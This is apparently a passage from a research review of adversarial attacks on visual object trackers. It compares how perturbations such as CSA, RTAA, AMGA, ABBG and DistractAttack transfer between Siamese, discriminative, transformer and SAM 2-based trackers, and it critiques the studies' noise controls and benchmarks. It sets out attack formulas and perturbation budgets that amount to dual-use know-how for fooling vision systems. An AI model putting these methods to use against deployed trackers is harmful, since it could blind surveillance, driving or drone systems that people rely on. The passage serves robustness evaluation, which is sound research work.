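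Even the small drops may not be specific to CSA, because Yan and colleagues compared it with random noise only on SiamRPN++. In other studies, random noise lowered DiMP's success score on LaSOT by 0.009 to 0.056, depending on the strength of the noise. A drop at the upper end of that range would account for most of CSA's effect on DiMP.

In *Temporally-Transferable Perturbations*, Nakka and Salzmann (2020) also trained a generator on SiamRPN++, but theirs makes one perturbation per video. The generator computes the perturbation from the template, and the attacker adds it to the search region of every later frame. Generating it takes 8 milliseconds, however long the video is.

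The attack keeps CSA's loss and adds a term that makes a false object appear. SiamRPN++ scores candidates on a grid of 25 by 25 positions, and the new term raises the score of a candidate four positions below the centre. The tracker moves its box there, the next search region moves with it, and the same pattern pushes the box again.

The table gives success scores in percent on OTB100, with no pixel value changed by more than 8. Here, CSA alters both the template and the search region.

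| Victim tracker | Backbone | Clean | CSA | One perturbation, no false object | One perturbation, with false object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SiamRPN++ (the surrogate) | ResNet | 69.0 | 33.1 | 38.7 | 14.9 |
| SiamMask | ResNet | 64.7 | 20.2 | 29.4 | 16.0 |
| SiamRPN++ | MobileNet | 65.1 | 26.3 | 34.7 | 21.7 |
| SiamFC | AlexNet | 56.9 | 57.5 | 57.7 | 55.9 |

SiamMask, which also outlines the object, and the MobileNet version of SiamRPN++ are about as vulnerable as the surrogate. CSA lowers their scores even more than it lowers the score of the ResNet version it was trained on. The attacks have almost no effect on SiamFC. Nakka and Salzmann suspect this is because SiamFC has both a different backbone and a different head, which only produces a similarity map.

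These experiments did not include random noise, but it can't explain the drops. In a later study, random noise that changed each pixel value by up to 10 lowered the MobileNet version's success score by about 13 points, far less than the 43 points here.

The false object probably transfers well because the trackers share the same crop. The attacker adds the pattern directly to the search region, so it always appears in the same place relative to the centre. The attack works on the MobileNet version, which comes from the same paper as the ResNet version and has the same head but a different backbone. This suggests that a shared head and crop matter more for transfer than a shared backbone. But DaSiamRPN, which also has this type of head, lost little under CSA.

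### A painted car and three Siamese trackers

Transfer can fail completely even between Siamese trackers. In *STA*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2019) designed paint patterns for a 3D model of a car and tested them in 60-frame rendered clips of the car driving across a bridge and passing behind five columns.

The paint is on the car from the first frame, so it also appears in the template. The attacker therefore has to keep the tracker from matching two images of the same painted car. Wu and colleagues render the painted car twice and adjust the paint to lower the surrogate's similarity score for the two images. They vary the distance, angle and lighting so that the pattern works from many viewpoints. For DaSiamRPN, they optimize the paint to make every candidate look like background.

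The score doesn't have to reach zero. Siamese trackers combine the similarity s at each position with a bonus w for positions near the centre of the search region:

final score = (1 − c) · s + c · w,

where c sets the weight of the bonus. If the paint makes the car score only slightly higher than the road, the bonus decides and the box stays near its old position while the car drives on. The car is then further from the centre in the next frame, which makes its final score lower still.

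The table gives the mean IoU for each tracker. The last four columns name the surrogate used to design the paint.

| Victim tracker | Original car | Random paint | SiamFC | SiamVGG | DaSiamRPN | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SiamFC | 0.828 | 0.834 | 0.174 | 0.838 | 0.862 | 0.103 |
| SiamVGG | 0.870 | 0.863 | 0.817 | 0.594 | 0.879 | 0.767 |
| DaSiamRPN | 0.590 | 0.567 | 0.581 | 0.581 | 0.137 | 0.147 |

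Paint designed for one tracker disrupts that tracker but barely affects the others. The largest transferred effect is a drop from 0.870 to 0.817, with SiamFC as the surrogate and SiamVGG as the victim. In three cases, the paint makes the car slightly easier to track.

Wu and colleagues then designed paint against all three trackers in turn. This paint fools SiamFC and DaSiamRPN thoroughly. It leaves SiamVGG at 0.767, a weaker effect than that of paint designed for SiamVGG alone. This isn't transfer, because the attacker needs the weights of all three trackers.

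The better test is to design the paint on two trackers and show it to the third. With SiamVGG and DaSiamRPN as surrogates, SiamFC still scores 0.877. With SiamFC and SiamVGG, DaSiamRPN scores 0.587. Only SiamVGG's score falls, to 0.798, and most of that drop already appears with SiamFC as the only surrogate, so adding a second surrogate barely helps.

These results fit the idea that trackers must share several parts for a perturbation to transfer. SiamFC and SiamVGG have the same simple head but different backbones, AlexNet and VGG-16. SiamFC and DaSiamRPN both have AlexNet-type backbones but different heads, and no pair among the three shares both parts. However, the evidence comes from one car in one simulated scene, and paint that must work from many angles is a harder case than noise on a search region.

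### Combining perturbations from past frames

RTAA was originally a white-box attack. Jia, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Deep Object Tracking against Adversarial Attacks*, developed a version meant to transfer. The attacker pushes the surrogate's outputs away from the correct labels and towards false ones. To make the false labels, the attacker swaps object and background and randomly moves and resizes the box.

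The white-box version uses only the sign of the gradient, which changes all pixels by the same amount. The transfer version keeps the relative sizes. For a loss L with gradient ∇L, the perturbation for frame t is

G_t = L · ∇L / ‖∇L‖².

The attacker then adds the perturbations of earlier frames with shrinking weights:

Ĝ_t = G_t + γ·G_{t−1} + γ²·G_{t−2} + …

This sum favours patterns that recur across frames. If γ is 0.5, a component that is the same in every frame becomes twice as strong, while the typical strength of one that changes at random grows by only about 15%. Recurring patterns are more likely to come from the object than from a passing background, so they may work better on other trackers.

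Jia and colleagues found that carrying perturbations forward made the white-box attack stronger. They did not test the transfer attack without this step, so we don't know how much it helps there.

They first changed only the backbone of SiamRPN++. The table gives success scores on OTB100, with random noise of the same strength for comparison.

| Victim's backbone | Clean | Random noise | Built on ResNet | Built on MobileNet | Built on AlexNet |
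|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 0.695 | 0.667 | – | 0.531 | 0.527 |
| MobileNet | 0.658 | 0.531 | 0.251 | – | 0.299 |
| AlexNet | 0.666 | 0.611 | 0.546 | 0.571 | – |

Every transferred perturbation is more effective than random noise, but transferred attacks are much weaker when the backbone differs. The white-box attack lowers the ResNet version's score to 0.038, while either transferred attack lowers it only to about 0.53.

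Jia and colleagues conclude that complex backbones make better surrogates, and ResNet beats the alternative surrogate on both other versions. But the choice of victim matters more than the choice of surrogate. The attack lowers the score by 0.280 more than noise does when transferred from ResNet to MobileNet, but by only 0.136 more from MobileNet to ResNet.

The angle between the two gradients is the same in both directions, so similarity alone doesn't easily explain this gap. The victim's sensitivity, the other factor in the formula, could explain it. Random noise also hurts the MobileNet version much more than the ResNet version. This may partly explain why Nakka and Salzmann's generator worked so well on a tracker with a MobileNet backbone.

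On UAV123, the MobileNet version again loses the most, while the ResNet and AlexNet versions lose similar amounts.

Jia and colleagues used the ResNet version as the surrogate for four other trackers. RT-MDNet trains a classifier during the video to separate the object from its background. Each cell gives the success scores on clean video, under random noise and under the transferred attack.

| Victim tracker | OTB100 | LaSOT |
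|---|---|---|
| SiamCAR | 0.697 / 0.679 / 0.325 | 0.516 / 0.496 / 0.288 |
| DiMP | 0.686 / 0.674 / 0.532 | 0.560 / 0.551 / 0.379 |
| TransT | 0.690 / 0.654 / 0.577 | 0.654 / 0.560 / 0.435 |
| RT-MDNet | 0.643 / 0.559 / 0.516 | 0.325 / 0.312 / 0.268 |

SiamCAR, the other Siamese tracker, loses by far the most on OTB100, although the paper's text gives its attacked score as 0.352 rather than 0.325. RT-MDNet loses only 0.043 more under attack than under random noise. SiamCAR, DiMP and TransT all have ResNet-50 backbones like the surrogate, but the amount they lose beyond the effect of noise ranges from 0.354 to 0.077. The loss evidently depends heavily on how the rest of the tracker uses the features.

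The differences are smaller on VOT2018, where expected average overlap falls by 64% for SiamCAR, 60% for DiMP, 58% for TransT and 32% for RT-MDNet. VOT restarts a tracker after it fails, so even a perturbation that works only occasionally has many chances to cause a failure.

Against SiamRPN++, the best transferred version of RTAA lowers success on OTB100 by 16.8 points. That is close to the 19.6-point drop from the IoU attack, which needs many queries per frame, and well above the 6.6-point drop from transferred SPARK. But the surrogate here is another version of SiamRPN++, so the attacker already knows almost everything about the victim except its backbone.

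### Image classifiers as surrogates

An attacker who doesn't know the victim's design can try not to depend on any one surrogate. One option is to attack general features instead of a particular output, as Yao and colleagues did in 2023 by targeting the features most important to the object. Another is to use many surrogates, as AMGA did in May 2025 with ordinary image classifiers, which are easy to download but aren't trackers.

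Tian and colleagues use eight of them: InceptionV3, ResNet-152, MobileNetV2, DenseNet-161, VGG-19, AlexNet, SqueezeNet and Wide ResNet-50. The attack goes through the following steps.

1. The attacker draws n + 1 classifiers at random.
2. In the meta-training step, they combine the class probabilities p_i of the first n classifiers into Σ β_i · p_i(x). The weights β_i add up to 1 and are learned during the attack. L is the cross-entropy between this mixture and the frame's label y, so it rises as the mixture becomes less confident in y.
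3. They raise L over several rounds with momentum: m_{k+1} = μ·m_k + ∇L/‖∇L‖ and δ_{k+1} = δ_k + α·sign(m_{k+1}).
4. In the meta-testing step, they take one more step on the classifier they held back: δ_test = δ_train + α·sign(∇L_test(x + δ_train, y)).
5. They blur the result and add it to the frame: x̃ = x + δ_test ∗ G_σ, where ∗ stands for convolution and G_σ(u, v) = exp(−(u² + v²)/2σ²)/(2πσ²).

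In each round, the attacker also randomly rescales and pads the frame, so that the noise doesn't depend on one exact image size.

Tian and colleagues set μ to 0.9, so a gradient from ten rounds earlier keeps 35% of its original weight. This smooths out the changes caused by drawing different classifiers. The blur has a standard deviation σ of one pixel. It removes about 99% of a wave with a two-pixel period but keeps 93% of one with a 16-pixel period, so AMGA's noise is mostly low-frequency.

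Despite its name, the meta-testing step also changes the perturbation. As written, it is an ordinary gradient step on another classifier. It is also unclear where the label y comes from, since tracking videos are labeled with boxes, not ImageNet classes. Presumably y is the classifiers' prediction on the clean frame.

### AMGA on seven trackers

The table gives success scores on OTB2015, another name for OTB100. The last column is the difference between the scores under random noise and under attack.

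| Victim tracker | Clean | Random noise | AMGA | Loss beyond noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SiamCAR | 0.673 | 0.645 | 0.533 | 0.112 |
| SiamRPN++ | 0.639 | 0.626 | 0.420 | 0.206 |
| DiMP | 0.664 | 0.648 | 0.363 | 0.285 |
| TransT | 0.678 | 0.648 | 0.464 | 0.184 |
| MixFormer | 0.690 | 0.639 | 0.388 | 0.251 |
| OSTrack | 0.676 | 0.592 | 0.374 | 0.218 |
| SeqTrack | 0.687 | 0.623 | 0.386 | 0.237 |

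AMGA works on all seven trackers, although none of its surrogate models is a tracker. Noise accounts for 28% of OSTrack's total loss but only 5% of DiMP's.

A shared backbone doesn't explain these results. All eight surrogates are convolutional networks, yet the trackers with transformer backbones (MixFormer, OSTrack and SeqTrack) lose more beyond noise on average than the four with ResNet backbones, 0.235 compared with 0.197. On LaSOT, the averages are 0.218 and 0.185. Wang and colleagues found the opposite among image classifiers, where transformers were harder to fool.

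Comparing AMGA with RTAA gives some support to the shared-parts explanation. For the three trackers that both studies attacked, the table shows how much more performance was lost under attack than under noise.

| Victim tracker | OTB100, RTAA from SiamRPN++ | OTB100, AMGA | LaSOT, RTAA from SiamRPN++ | LaSOT, AMGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SiamCAR | 0.354 | 0.112 | 0.208 | 0.204 |
| DiMP | 0.142 | 0.285 | 0.172 | 0.142 |
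| TransT | 0.077 | 0.184 | 0.125 | 0.183 |

On OTB100, the Siamese surrogate is three times as effective as the classifiers against SiamCAR, its close relative, while the classifiers are at least twice as effective against DiMP and TransT. This pattern mostly disappears on LaSOT. Where it holds, an attacker would do best with a tracker similar to the victim, but would do better with a mixed set of classifiers if the victim's design is unknown. The studies also used noise of different strengths, and in their controls, random noise lowered TransT's LaSOT score by 0.094 in the RTAA study but by only 0.001 in the AMGA study.

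### How strong AMGA's noise is

Tian and colleagues state no limit on the change per pixel. They do report a peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which measures the size of the noise on a logarithmic scale:

PSNR = 20 · log₁₀(255 / typical change).

At the standard setting, the PSNR is 31.76 decibels, so the typical change to a pixel value is about 6.6 out of 255. RTAA allows changes of up to 10, but most may be much smaller.

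PSNR also gives reason to doubt their test of different amounts of blur. A σ of 0.5, 1 and 2 gave PSNRs of 26.29, 31.76 and 27.81, which correspond to typical changes of 12.4, 6.6 and 10.4. Blurring a fixed pattern more can only weaken it, so the noise before blurring must have been stronger at σ = 2 than at σ = 1. The greater damage at σ = 0.5 may therefore come from noise almost twice as strong as at σ = 1, rather than from the lighter blur.

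The random-noise control has a related weakness. Tian and colleagues describe it as Gaussian noise of equivalent magnitude but don't mention blurring it. Low-frequency noise tends to degrade image classifiers more than fine noise of the same strength does, so some of AMGA's lead may come from the blur alone. Testing random noise with the same blur and PSNR would show whether it does.

It is also unclear which frames they altered. They say they applied the perturbation to the initial frame, but also discuss how the noise changes between consecutive frames and report an attack speed of 1.1 frames per second, which suggests they used a new perturbation for every frame.

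### Which parts of AMGA matter

Tian and colleagues tested the components on SiamRPN++, again on OTB2015.

| Version | Success | Drop from clean score |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.626 | 0.013 |
| Random rescaling and padding | 0.545 | 0.094 |
| Meta-training and meta-testing | 0.507 | 0.132 |
| Full attack without momentum | 0.494 | 0.145 |
| Full attack without blur | 0.485 | 0.154 |
| Full attack | 0.420 | 0.219 |

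Removing either momentum or blur reduces the attack's effect by about a third. Momentum also improved transfer considerably in the classifier experiments.

The test doesn't include a version that attacks all the classifiers together without holding one out, so the benefit of meta-training and meta-testing may come entirely from using several surrogates. A second surrogate helped little in the painted-car experiment, but AMGA has eight to draw from and can change every pixel.

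AMGA lowers the success score of SiamRPN++ by 21.9 points, slightly more than the IoU attack's 19.6. The figures are only loosely comparable, because the IoU attack's comes from tests in which the clean tracker scored 0.695 instead of 0.639, and the noise may have had a different strength. AMGA makes no queries, but it needs many gradients from large classifiers for each frame, and it runs slower than the IoU attack, at 1.1 frames per second against 1.5 in the same comparison.

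### Trackers that share SAM 2's weights

Transfer is much easier with trackers built on SAM 2. *Distractors are the Real Enemy*, from November 2026, introduces DistractAttack and tests it on SAM 2.1 and several trackers derived from it, including SAMURAI, which uses the object's motion to choose what to store in memory, and DAM4SAM, whose memory is designed to handle similar-looking objects.

The attacker runs two copies of the surrogate, one on clean video and one on altered video. The attacker looks for distractors, which are regions that the tracker might confuse with the object. A region qualifies if its features resemble the object's, if an outline that the tracker rejected covers it, or if the attention of the attacked copy shifts towards it. The loss has three equally weighted terms that erase the object's outline, move it onto the distractors and make the object's features resemble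 theirs. The attacker takes ten gradient-sign steps.

In the whole-video setting, the attacker adds the same perturbation to every frame, changing each pixel value by at most 8. In the one-shot setting, the attacker alters only the marked first frame, changing each pixel value by at most 4. The table gives the VOTS quality score, where lower values mean a stronger attack.

| Setting | SAM 2.1 clean | SAM 2.1 attacked directly | Transfer between SAM 2.1 and its variants |
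|---|---|---|---|
| Whole video | 0.836 | 0.420 | 0.447 to 0.642 |
| First frame only | 0.836 | 0.076 | 0.076 to 0.192 |

The one-shot attack keeps at least 85% of its effect when it transfers, assuming the variants' clean scores are close to 0.836. The whole-video attack keeps between 47% and 94%. These figures have no random-noise control, but AttackSAM, an older attack, lowers quality only to 0.798 at the same limit in the whole-video setting, so noise alone probably does little harm.

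All these trackers use the same large SAM 2.1 checkpoint, so they share backbone weights, head weights and training data. They also resize the whole frame to 1024 by 1024 pixels, so the noise can't become misaligned with a moving search region. They differ mainly in how they choose and use memories.

The one-shot attack may transfer better because all the variants process the first frame in almost the same way and keep the result in memory, while their differences matter more in later frames. The attack is also only loosely black-box, since the attacker has most of the victim's weights.

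Transfer between different sizes of SAM 2.1 is a harder test, since each size has its own weights. *Distractors are the Real Enemy* reports that the attack also works across the four sizes. The paper doesn't test any tracker outside the SAM 2 family, such as OSTrack, so we can't tell from its results how well the attack transfers between trackers that don't share a design and training data.

*Out of Sight, Out of Track* (Bouzidi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example, for multi-object trackers, of why an attack's loss must suit the victim's design. The tracker MOTRv2 carries its record of each object forward, whereas the Hijacking attack was written for trackers that detect objects first and link them afterwards. On crowded street scenes, Hijacking lowered MOTRv2's accuracy score only from 59.6 to 58.3, while the paper's own attack, FADE, lowered it to 29.6.

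## Siamese, discriminative and transformer trackers under the same attacks

Most attack papers each test one new method on a few trackers under its own settings, so it is hard to tell from their results whether one tracker family is harder to fool than another. Nourilenjan Nokabadi and colleagues ran four published attacks on seven trackers from all three families: two Siamese (SiamRPN and DaSiamRPN), two discriminative (DiMP and PrDiMP) and three transformer trackers (TransT, MixFormer and ROMTrack). They used the code and weights released by the original developers.

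The IoU attack and CSA served as black-box attacks, and CSA generated its perturbations with networks trained on SiamRPN++. SPARK and RTAA used the victim tracker's gradients. Jia and colleagues had not tested the IoU attack on a transformer tracker when they introduced it.

### Which attacks run on which trackers

Only the IoU attack ran on all seven trackers.

| Attack | What it needs from the victim | SiamRPN, DaSiamRPN | TransT | MixFormer, ROMTrack | DiMP, PrDiMP |
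|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IoU attack | The predicted box | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| CSA, transferred | A template and a search region to alter | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| SPARK | Gradients, and a label and box for each candidate | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| RTAA | Gradients, and a label and box for each candidate | Yes | Yes | No | No |

SiamRPN, DaSiamRPN and TransT output a score and a box for every candidate, so SPARK and RTAA work on them without modification. MixFormer and ROMTrack output a single box, so the attacker has no candidate labels to falsify. DiMP and PrDiMP also predict the final box directly, without box corrections for a list of candidates.

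An attacker who has the weights can get around this by writing a different loss. In their 2024 paper on RTAA, Jia and colleagues attacked DiMP through its training loss. DiMP's success score on OTB100 fell from 0.686 to 0.064, while random noise of the same strength lowered it only to 0.674.

The single-box transformers are no safer. *Adversarial Bounding Boxes Generation (ABBG) Attack against Visual Object Trackers* (Nokabadi, Lalonde and Gagné, 2024) introduces a loss that requires only the tracker's final box. The attacker makes 1,024 shifted and shrunken copies of the predicted box, keeps the ones that overlap it most, and adds up their distances from the prediction. Ten gradient steps on this loss, with each pixel value changed by at most 10 as in RTAA, lowered MixFormer's average overlap on GOT-10k from 0.696 to 0.002 and ROMTrack's from 0.729 to 0.006.

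Ye, Chen and colleagues (2024) report in *Security in Transformer Visual Trackers* that RTAA reduced MixFormer's average overlap from 0.716 to 0.048, but they don't explain how they obtained the candidate labels that the attack needs.

### Can CSA attack DiMP?

The most doubtful entry in the table is the "no" for CSA on the discriminative trackers. Nourilenjan Nokabadi and colleagues justify it by saying that DiMP and PrDiMP have no template and search region. But Yan and colleagues, who designed CSA, used it on DiMP with some success.

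The disagreement probably arises because CSA has two generators, one for the template and one for the search region. DiMP uses a learned filter instead of a fixed template, so the template generator has no obvious use against it. But DiMP still crops each new frame around the object's last position, and an attacker can add noise to that crop. Yan and colleagues altered only the search region, whereas Nourilenjan Nokabadi and colleagues used both generators.

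In *Universal, Transferable Adversarial Perturbations for Visual Object Trackers*, Nakka and Salzmann (2022) also build perturbations on SiamRPN++, and report that a single pattern for a whole video transfers well to DiMP and several other trackers. "Search region only" would therefore be a better entry than "no".

Without these tests, the seven-tracker comparison has no transfer results for the discriminative family. In the LaSOT tests by Yan and colleagues, CSA reduced DiMP's success score by 12.0% and DaSiamRPN's by 12.7%. CSA also damaged DaSiamRPN the most on GOT-10k, so DiMP might have done badly there too.

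### Losses on GOT-10k

The table shows average overlap on GOT-10k with and without the IoU attack, and the share of the clean score that each black-box attack removed.

| Tracker | Family | Clean | Under IoU attack | Loss, IoU attack | Loss, CSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransT | Transformer | 0.723 | 0.532 | 26.4% | 6.1% |
| ROMTrack | Transformer | 0.729 | 0.597 | 18.1% | 1.8% |
| DaSiamRPN | Siamese | 0.389 | 0.320 | 17.7% | 19.3% |
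| SiamRPN | Siamese | 0.406 | 0.364 | 10.3% | 5.9% |
| MixFormer | Transformer | 0.696 | 0.625 | 10.2% | 8.3% |
| PrDiMP | Discriminative | 0.645 | 0.585 | 9.3% | – |
| DiMP | Discriminative | 0.602 | 0.549 | 8.8% | – |

For comparison, the white-box RTAA attack removed 93.4% of TransT's average overlap, but its noise can be very visible. When Nokabadi and colleagues tested RTAA on VOT2022 against TransT-M, a later version of TransT that also outlines the object, the altered search regions had an SSIM of only 0.60. Their own ABBG attack removed nearly all of the tracker's expected average overlap in the same setting with an SSIM of 0.895, so an attacker with gradients doesn't need such heavy distortion.

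A tracker's family is a poor predictor of how much performance it loses under the IoU attack. The transformers lose between 10% and 26%, and the two Siamese trackers lose 10% and 18%. The discriminative trackers each lose about 9%, but PrDiMP is a modified version of DiMP, so their similar results are hardly independent evidence about the whole family.

The trackers rank differently under CSA than under the IoU attack. ROMTrack has the second-largest loss under the IoU attack and the smallest under CSA. DaSiamRPN loses the most under CSA, perhaps because it is closely related to the surrogate, SiamRPN++, but SiamRPN is just as closely related and loses less than MixFormer.

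Nourilenjan Nokabadi and colleagues conclude that transformers are more robust if they relate the template to the search region more thoroughly. Of TransT, MixFormer and ROMTrack, TransT does the least of this processing and loses the most under the IoU attack. However, they describe ROMTrack's processing as heavier than MixFormer's, and ROMTrack loses almost twice as much as MixFormer. Under CSA, MixFormer loses more than TransT. The three trackers also have different backbones and output heads, so these results can't isolate the effect of this processing.

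### The better tracker can lose more

As a family, the transformers lose the largest share of their scores, but two of them have the highest scores under the IoU attack. MixFormer comes first at 0.625, followed by ROMTrack, PrDiMP, DiMP and TransT. SiamRPN loses only 10% but ends at 0.364, far below all three transformers. Nourilenjan Nokabadi and colleagues rank the discriminative trackers just behind the transformers, although PrDiMP and DiMP both score higher than TransT under this attack.

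The attacked score matters most to someone choosing a tracker. The share of its score that a tracker loses can penalise it for handling difficult videos, although this measure is meant to capture sensitivity to the attack. For example, a benchmark might have 50 easy clips and 50 hard ones, with an old tracker that follows only the easy clips and a new one that follows all 100. If an attack makes every tracker fail on half of the hard clips and none of the easy ones, the old tracker loses nothing and the new one loses 25%. Yet the new tracker still follows 75 clips to the old one's 50, and the attack affects both equally on the clips they can both follow.

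The ranking also depends on the overlap threshold. MixFormer loses slightly more average overlap than either discriminative tracker, but if we count only frames with an IoU above 0.75, MixFormer loses 17.2%, DiMP 19.7% and PrDiMP 22.0%. SiamRPN's share of such frames rises under attack, from 0.101 to 0.107. This is weak evidence about its robustness, because few of its boxes fit that well even on clean video.

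Some of the gap in clean scores may come from differences in training. For GOT-10k, Nourilenjan Nokabadi and colleagues used versions of MixFormer and ROMTrack made for that benchmark, but DaSiamRPN weights released for tests on OTB100.

### The same attack on other benchmarks

ROMTrack seems much more robust on UAV123, where the IoU attack reduced its success score by 4.1%, 6.1% and 8.8%, and its precision by 1.7%, 3.3% and 5.0%, at noise limits of 8,000, 10,000 and 12,000. The ten-step cap in this test may partly explain these small losses.

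Raising the noise limit by half roughly doubled the loss, so the attack was still far from its maximum effect. But in the same study, RTAA's effect on TransT stopped growing once the limit on the change to each pixel value reached about 10.

Ye and colleagues tested the IoU attack against TransT and MixFormer on three benchmarks. The table shows the share of each benchmark's main score that the attack removed.

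| Tracker | OTB100, success | GOT-10k, average overlap | VOT2018, expected average overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransT | 9.4% | 26.5% | 47.0% |
| MixFormer | 20.3% | 22.6% | 38.9% |

TransT loses less than half as much as MixFormer on OTB100, but more than MixFormer on the other two benchmarks. The robustness ranking of these two transformers therefore depends on the benchmark.

The GOT-10k figure for TransT is almost the same as the 26.4% that Nourilenjan Nokabadi and colleagues measured. For MixFormer, the two teams' results differ widely, at 22.6% and 10.2%. Their clean scores also differ, at 0.716 and 0.696, so they may have used different weights. The IoU attack's dependence on its random start could also contribute. This gap of 12 percentage points for a single tracker is larger than the difference in average loss between any two families in the seven-tracker study.

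### Boxes and outlines

Several recent transformer trackers can outline the object as well as put a box around it. *TrackPGD* (Nokabadi, Pequignot and colleagues, 2024) mainly presents a white-box attack on these outlines, but it also tests the IoU attack and CSA on OSTrackSTS, a version of OSTrack that adds an outline. The table combines the *TrackPGD* figure with results from the seven-tracker study and the ABBG paper. All scores are expected average overlap on VOT2022.

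| Tracker | Output | Clean | Under IoU attack | Loss, IoU attack | Loss, CSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransT-SEG | Box | 0.299 | 0.231 | 22.7% | 4.7% |
| MixFormerM | Box | 0.303 | 0.246 | 18.8% | Gain of 1.7% |
| TransT-SEG | Outline | 0.500 | 0.334 | 33.2% | 8.4% |
| TransT-M | Outline | 0.542 | 0.332 | 38.7% | 11.4% |
| MixFormerM | Outline | 0.589 | 0.359 | 39.1% | 4.6% |
| OSTrackSTS | Outline | 0.59 | 0.31 | 47.5% | 10.5% |

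Under attack, TransT-SEG's performance drops more than MixFormerM's when measured with boxes, but less when measured with outlines. MixFormerM uses a separate network, AlphaRefine, to draw the outline, so noise can spoil the outline even if the tracker locates the target correctly. MixFormerM's outline accuracy fell by 17.3%, compared with 5.2% for TransT-SEG, which tracks the target and draws its outline in one network. A comparison based on outlines therefore partly measures AlphaRefine's robustness.

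OSTrackSTS also uses AlphaRefine, but its performance drops mainly because it fails to follow the object. Under the IoU attack, the share of video it tracked successfully fell by 31%, while its accuracy fell by 8%.

MixFormerM's small gain under CSA suggests that changes of one or two percent may be due to chance. ROMTrack's 1.8% loss on GOT-10k is about as small, and neither result has a random-noise control or repeated runs.

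### Why later attacks do more damage

Attacks published in 2025 lowered transformers' scores much further. AMGA, the transfer attack built on image classifiers, cut SeqTrack's average overlap by 31% and MixFormer's by 24% on GOT-10k. The low-frequency query attack cut the success score of GRM, another transformer, by more than 70% on OTB100, LaSOT and UAV123. The larger drops could come from better attacks, stronger noise or other differences between the tests.

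Tian and colleagues tested AMGA on three of the seven trackers from the 2024 study, also on GOT-10k. Each figure below is a share of the tracker's clean average overlap. The last column is the difference between the losses under AMGA and under random noise.

| Tracker | IoU attack, 2024 study | Random noise, AMGA study | AMGA | AMGA beyond noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransT | 26.4% | 13.8% | 18.9% | 5.1% |
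| MixFormer | 10.2% | 5.3% | 23.9% | 18.6% |
| DiMP | 8.8% | 15.5% | 30.0% | 14.5% |

Of the three trackers, TransT loses the most under the IoU attack and the least under AMGA, while the opposite is true of DiMP.

For DiMP, noise strength is a likely explanation. Random noise in the AMGA study reduced its performance almost twice as much as the IoU attack's optimised noise did in the 2024 study. An optimised pattern should do more damage than a random one of the same strength, so the IoU attack probably used weaker noise. This is plausible because the IoU attack stops as soon as the box has moved far enough.

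Random noise removed only 5.3% of MixFormer's score, so AMGA's optimisation caused most of the damage. For TransT, noise accounts for most of the loss under AMGA. The 2024 study had no noise control, so we can't tell how much of TransT's 26.4% loss there came from the IoU attack's search.

Subtracting the noise loss also removes the apparent difference between families in the AMGA study. On GOT-10k, the remaining loss averages 16.8% for both the two Siamese trackers and the four transformers, and is 14.5% for DiMP, the only other tracker tested. The transformers differ far more among themselves, from 5.1% for TransT to 21.8% for OSTrack.

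The benchmark also has a large effect on the results within this study. AMGA removes 21% of SiamCAR's success score on OTB2015, the smallest loss among the seven trackers, but 51% on LaSOT, the largest.

A different benchmark can't explain the low-frequency attack's strong results, however. *Universal Low-Frequency Noise Black-Box Attack on Visual Object Tracking* reports that GRM's success score on UAV123 falls from 0.701 to 0.184, a loss of 74%. ROMTrack lost 6% on the same benchmark under the IoU attack at its usual limit. Both trackers are transformers from 2023 with almost equal clean scores.

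GRM is also no more vulnerable to the low-frequency attack than SiamRPN++, an older Siamese tracker. SiamRPN++ loses 73% on UAV123. On OTB100, SiamRPN++, GRM and another transformer, TrTr, each lose between 76% and 77%, while DiMP loses 62%. The large losses therefore come from the attack itself rather than from a weakness specific to transformers.

Stronger noise could account for much of this. If ROMTrack's loss kept growing at the rate measured between noise limits of 8,000 and 12,000, it would match GRM's at a limit of about 68,000, nearly seven times the usual one. This extrapolation goes far beyond the tested range, so the figure is only a rough guide. GRM's SSIM of 0.865 on UAV123 doesn't establish how strong the low-frequency noise was, because SSIM is not very sensitive to broad waves.

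### Which frames the attacker alters

The attacks also alter different parts of the video. The IoU attack changes every frame except the first, while CSA, as Nourilenjan Nokabadi and colleagues ran it, changes both the template and the search regions. It is unclear whether AMGA adds noise to the first frame only.

*Distractors are the Real Enemy* reports that, on trackers based on SAM 2, transferred noise in the first frame alone did far more damage than noise in every frame, even though each pixel value could change by only half as much. The whole-video attack uses one pattern that must work on many different frames, while the first-frame attack can fit its noise to a single image and then benefits from the tracker's memory of it.

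A fixed noise pattern also weakens over time. In a test on SAM 2.1, the attacker built the noise on frames 0 to 100 of ten videos and reused it unchanged at frames 400, 700 and 1000. The tracker's quality score recovered by 28.7% under DistractAttack and by 46.1% under another attack, UAP-SAM2. Two attacks that seem equally strong on short clips could therefore differ considerably on long ones.

These results don't show whether a first-frame attack would do as much damage to MixFormer or OSTrack, which lack SAM 2's memory. Running the same attack on these trackers with noise in only the first frame, only the later frames, and both would answer this.

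### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

A fair comparison of tracker families would use the same videos for every tracker and alter the same frames with the same noise strength. The strength needs to be equal both in the original frame and in the image that reaches the network. Suppose one tracker shrinks its crop to half the width and height by averaging each block of four pixels. This halves noise that is independent from pixel to pixel, but barely changes noise that varies slowly across the image. A second tracker that doesn't shrink its crop would receive the independent noise at full strength, and might look less robust for that reason alone.

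Researchers should run the random-noise control separately on each tracker, matching the attack's strength, frequencies and altered frames. Repeating the tests from several random starts would show whether a gap such as 10.3% for SiamRPN and 10.2% for MixFormer is larger than chance variation. For query attacks, researchers should also set the same maximum number of queries per frame for each tracker and count unfinished searches as failures.

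Comparing tracker families under transfer attacks requires a surrogate that doesn't favour any of them. Noise built on SiamRPN++ may work better against other Siamese trackers, so a weak attack on ROMTrack could reflect the choice of surrogate rather than the tracker's robustness. AMGA partly avoids this problem by using image classifiers as surrogates, but all of them are convolutional networks. A better test would repeat the attack with surrogates from each family and report results for every combination of surrogate and victim.

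The comparison should include a set of clips that every tracker follows when not under attack, to avoid penalising better trackers. It should report both the score under attack and the share of the original score that was lost. Training every tracker on the same videos would also help separate the effects of design and training data.

Finally, each tracker needs a white-box result at the same noise strength, because a small loss under the IoU attack could easily be mistaken for robustness. The IoU attack removed 10% of MixFormer's average overlap and 18% of ROMTrack's, while ABBG removed more than 99% for both.

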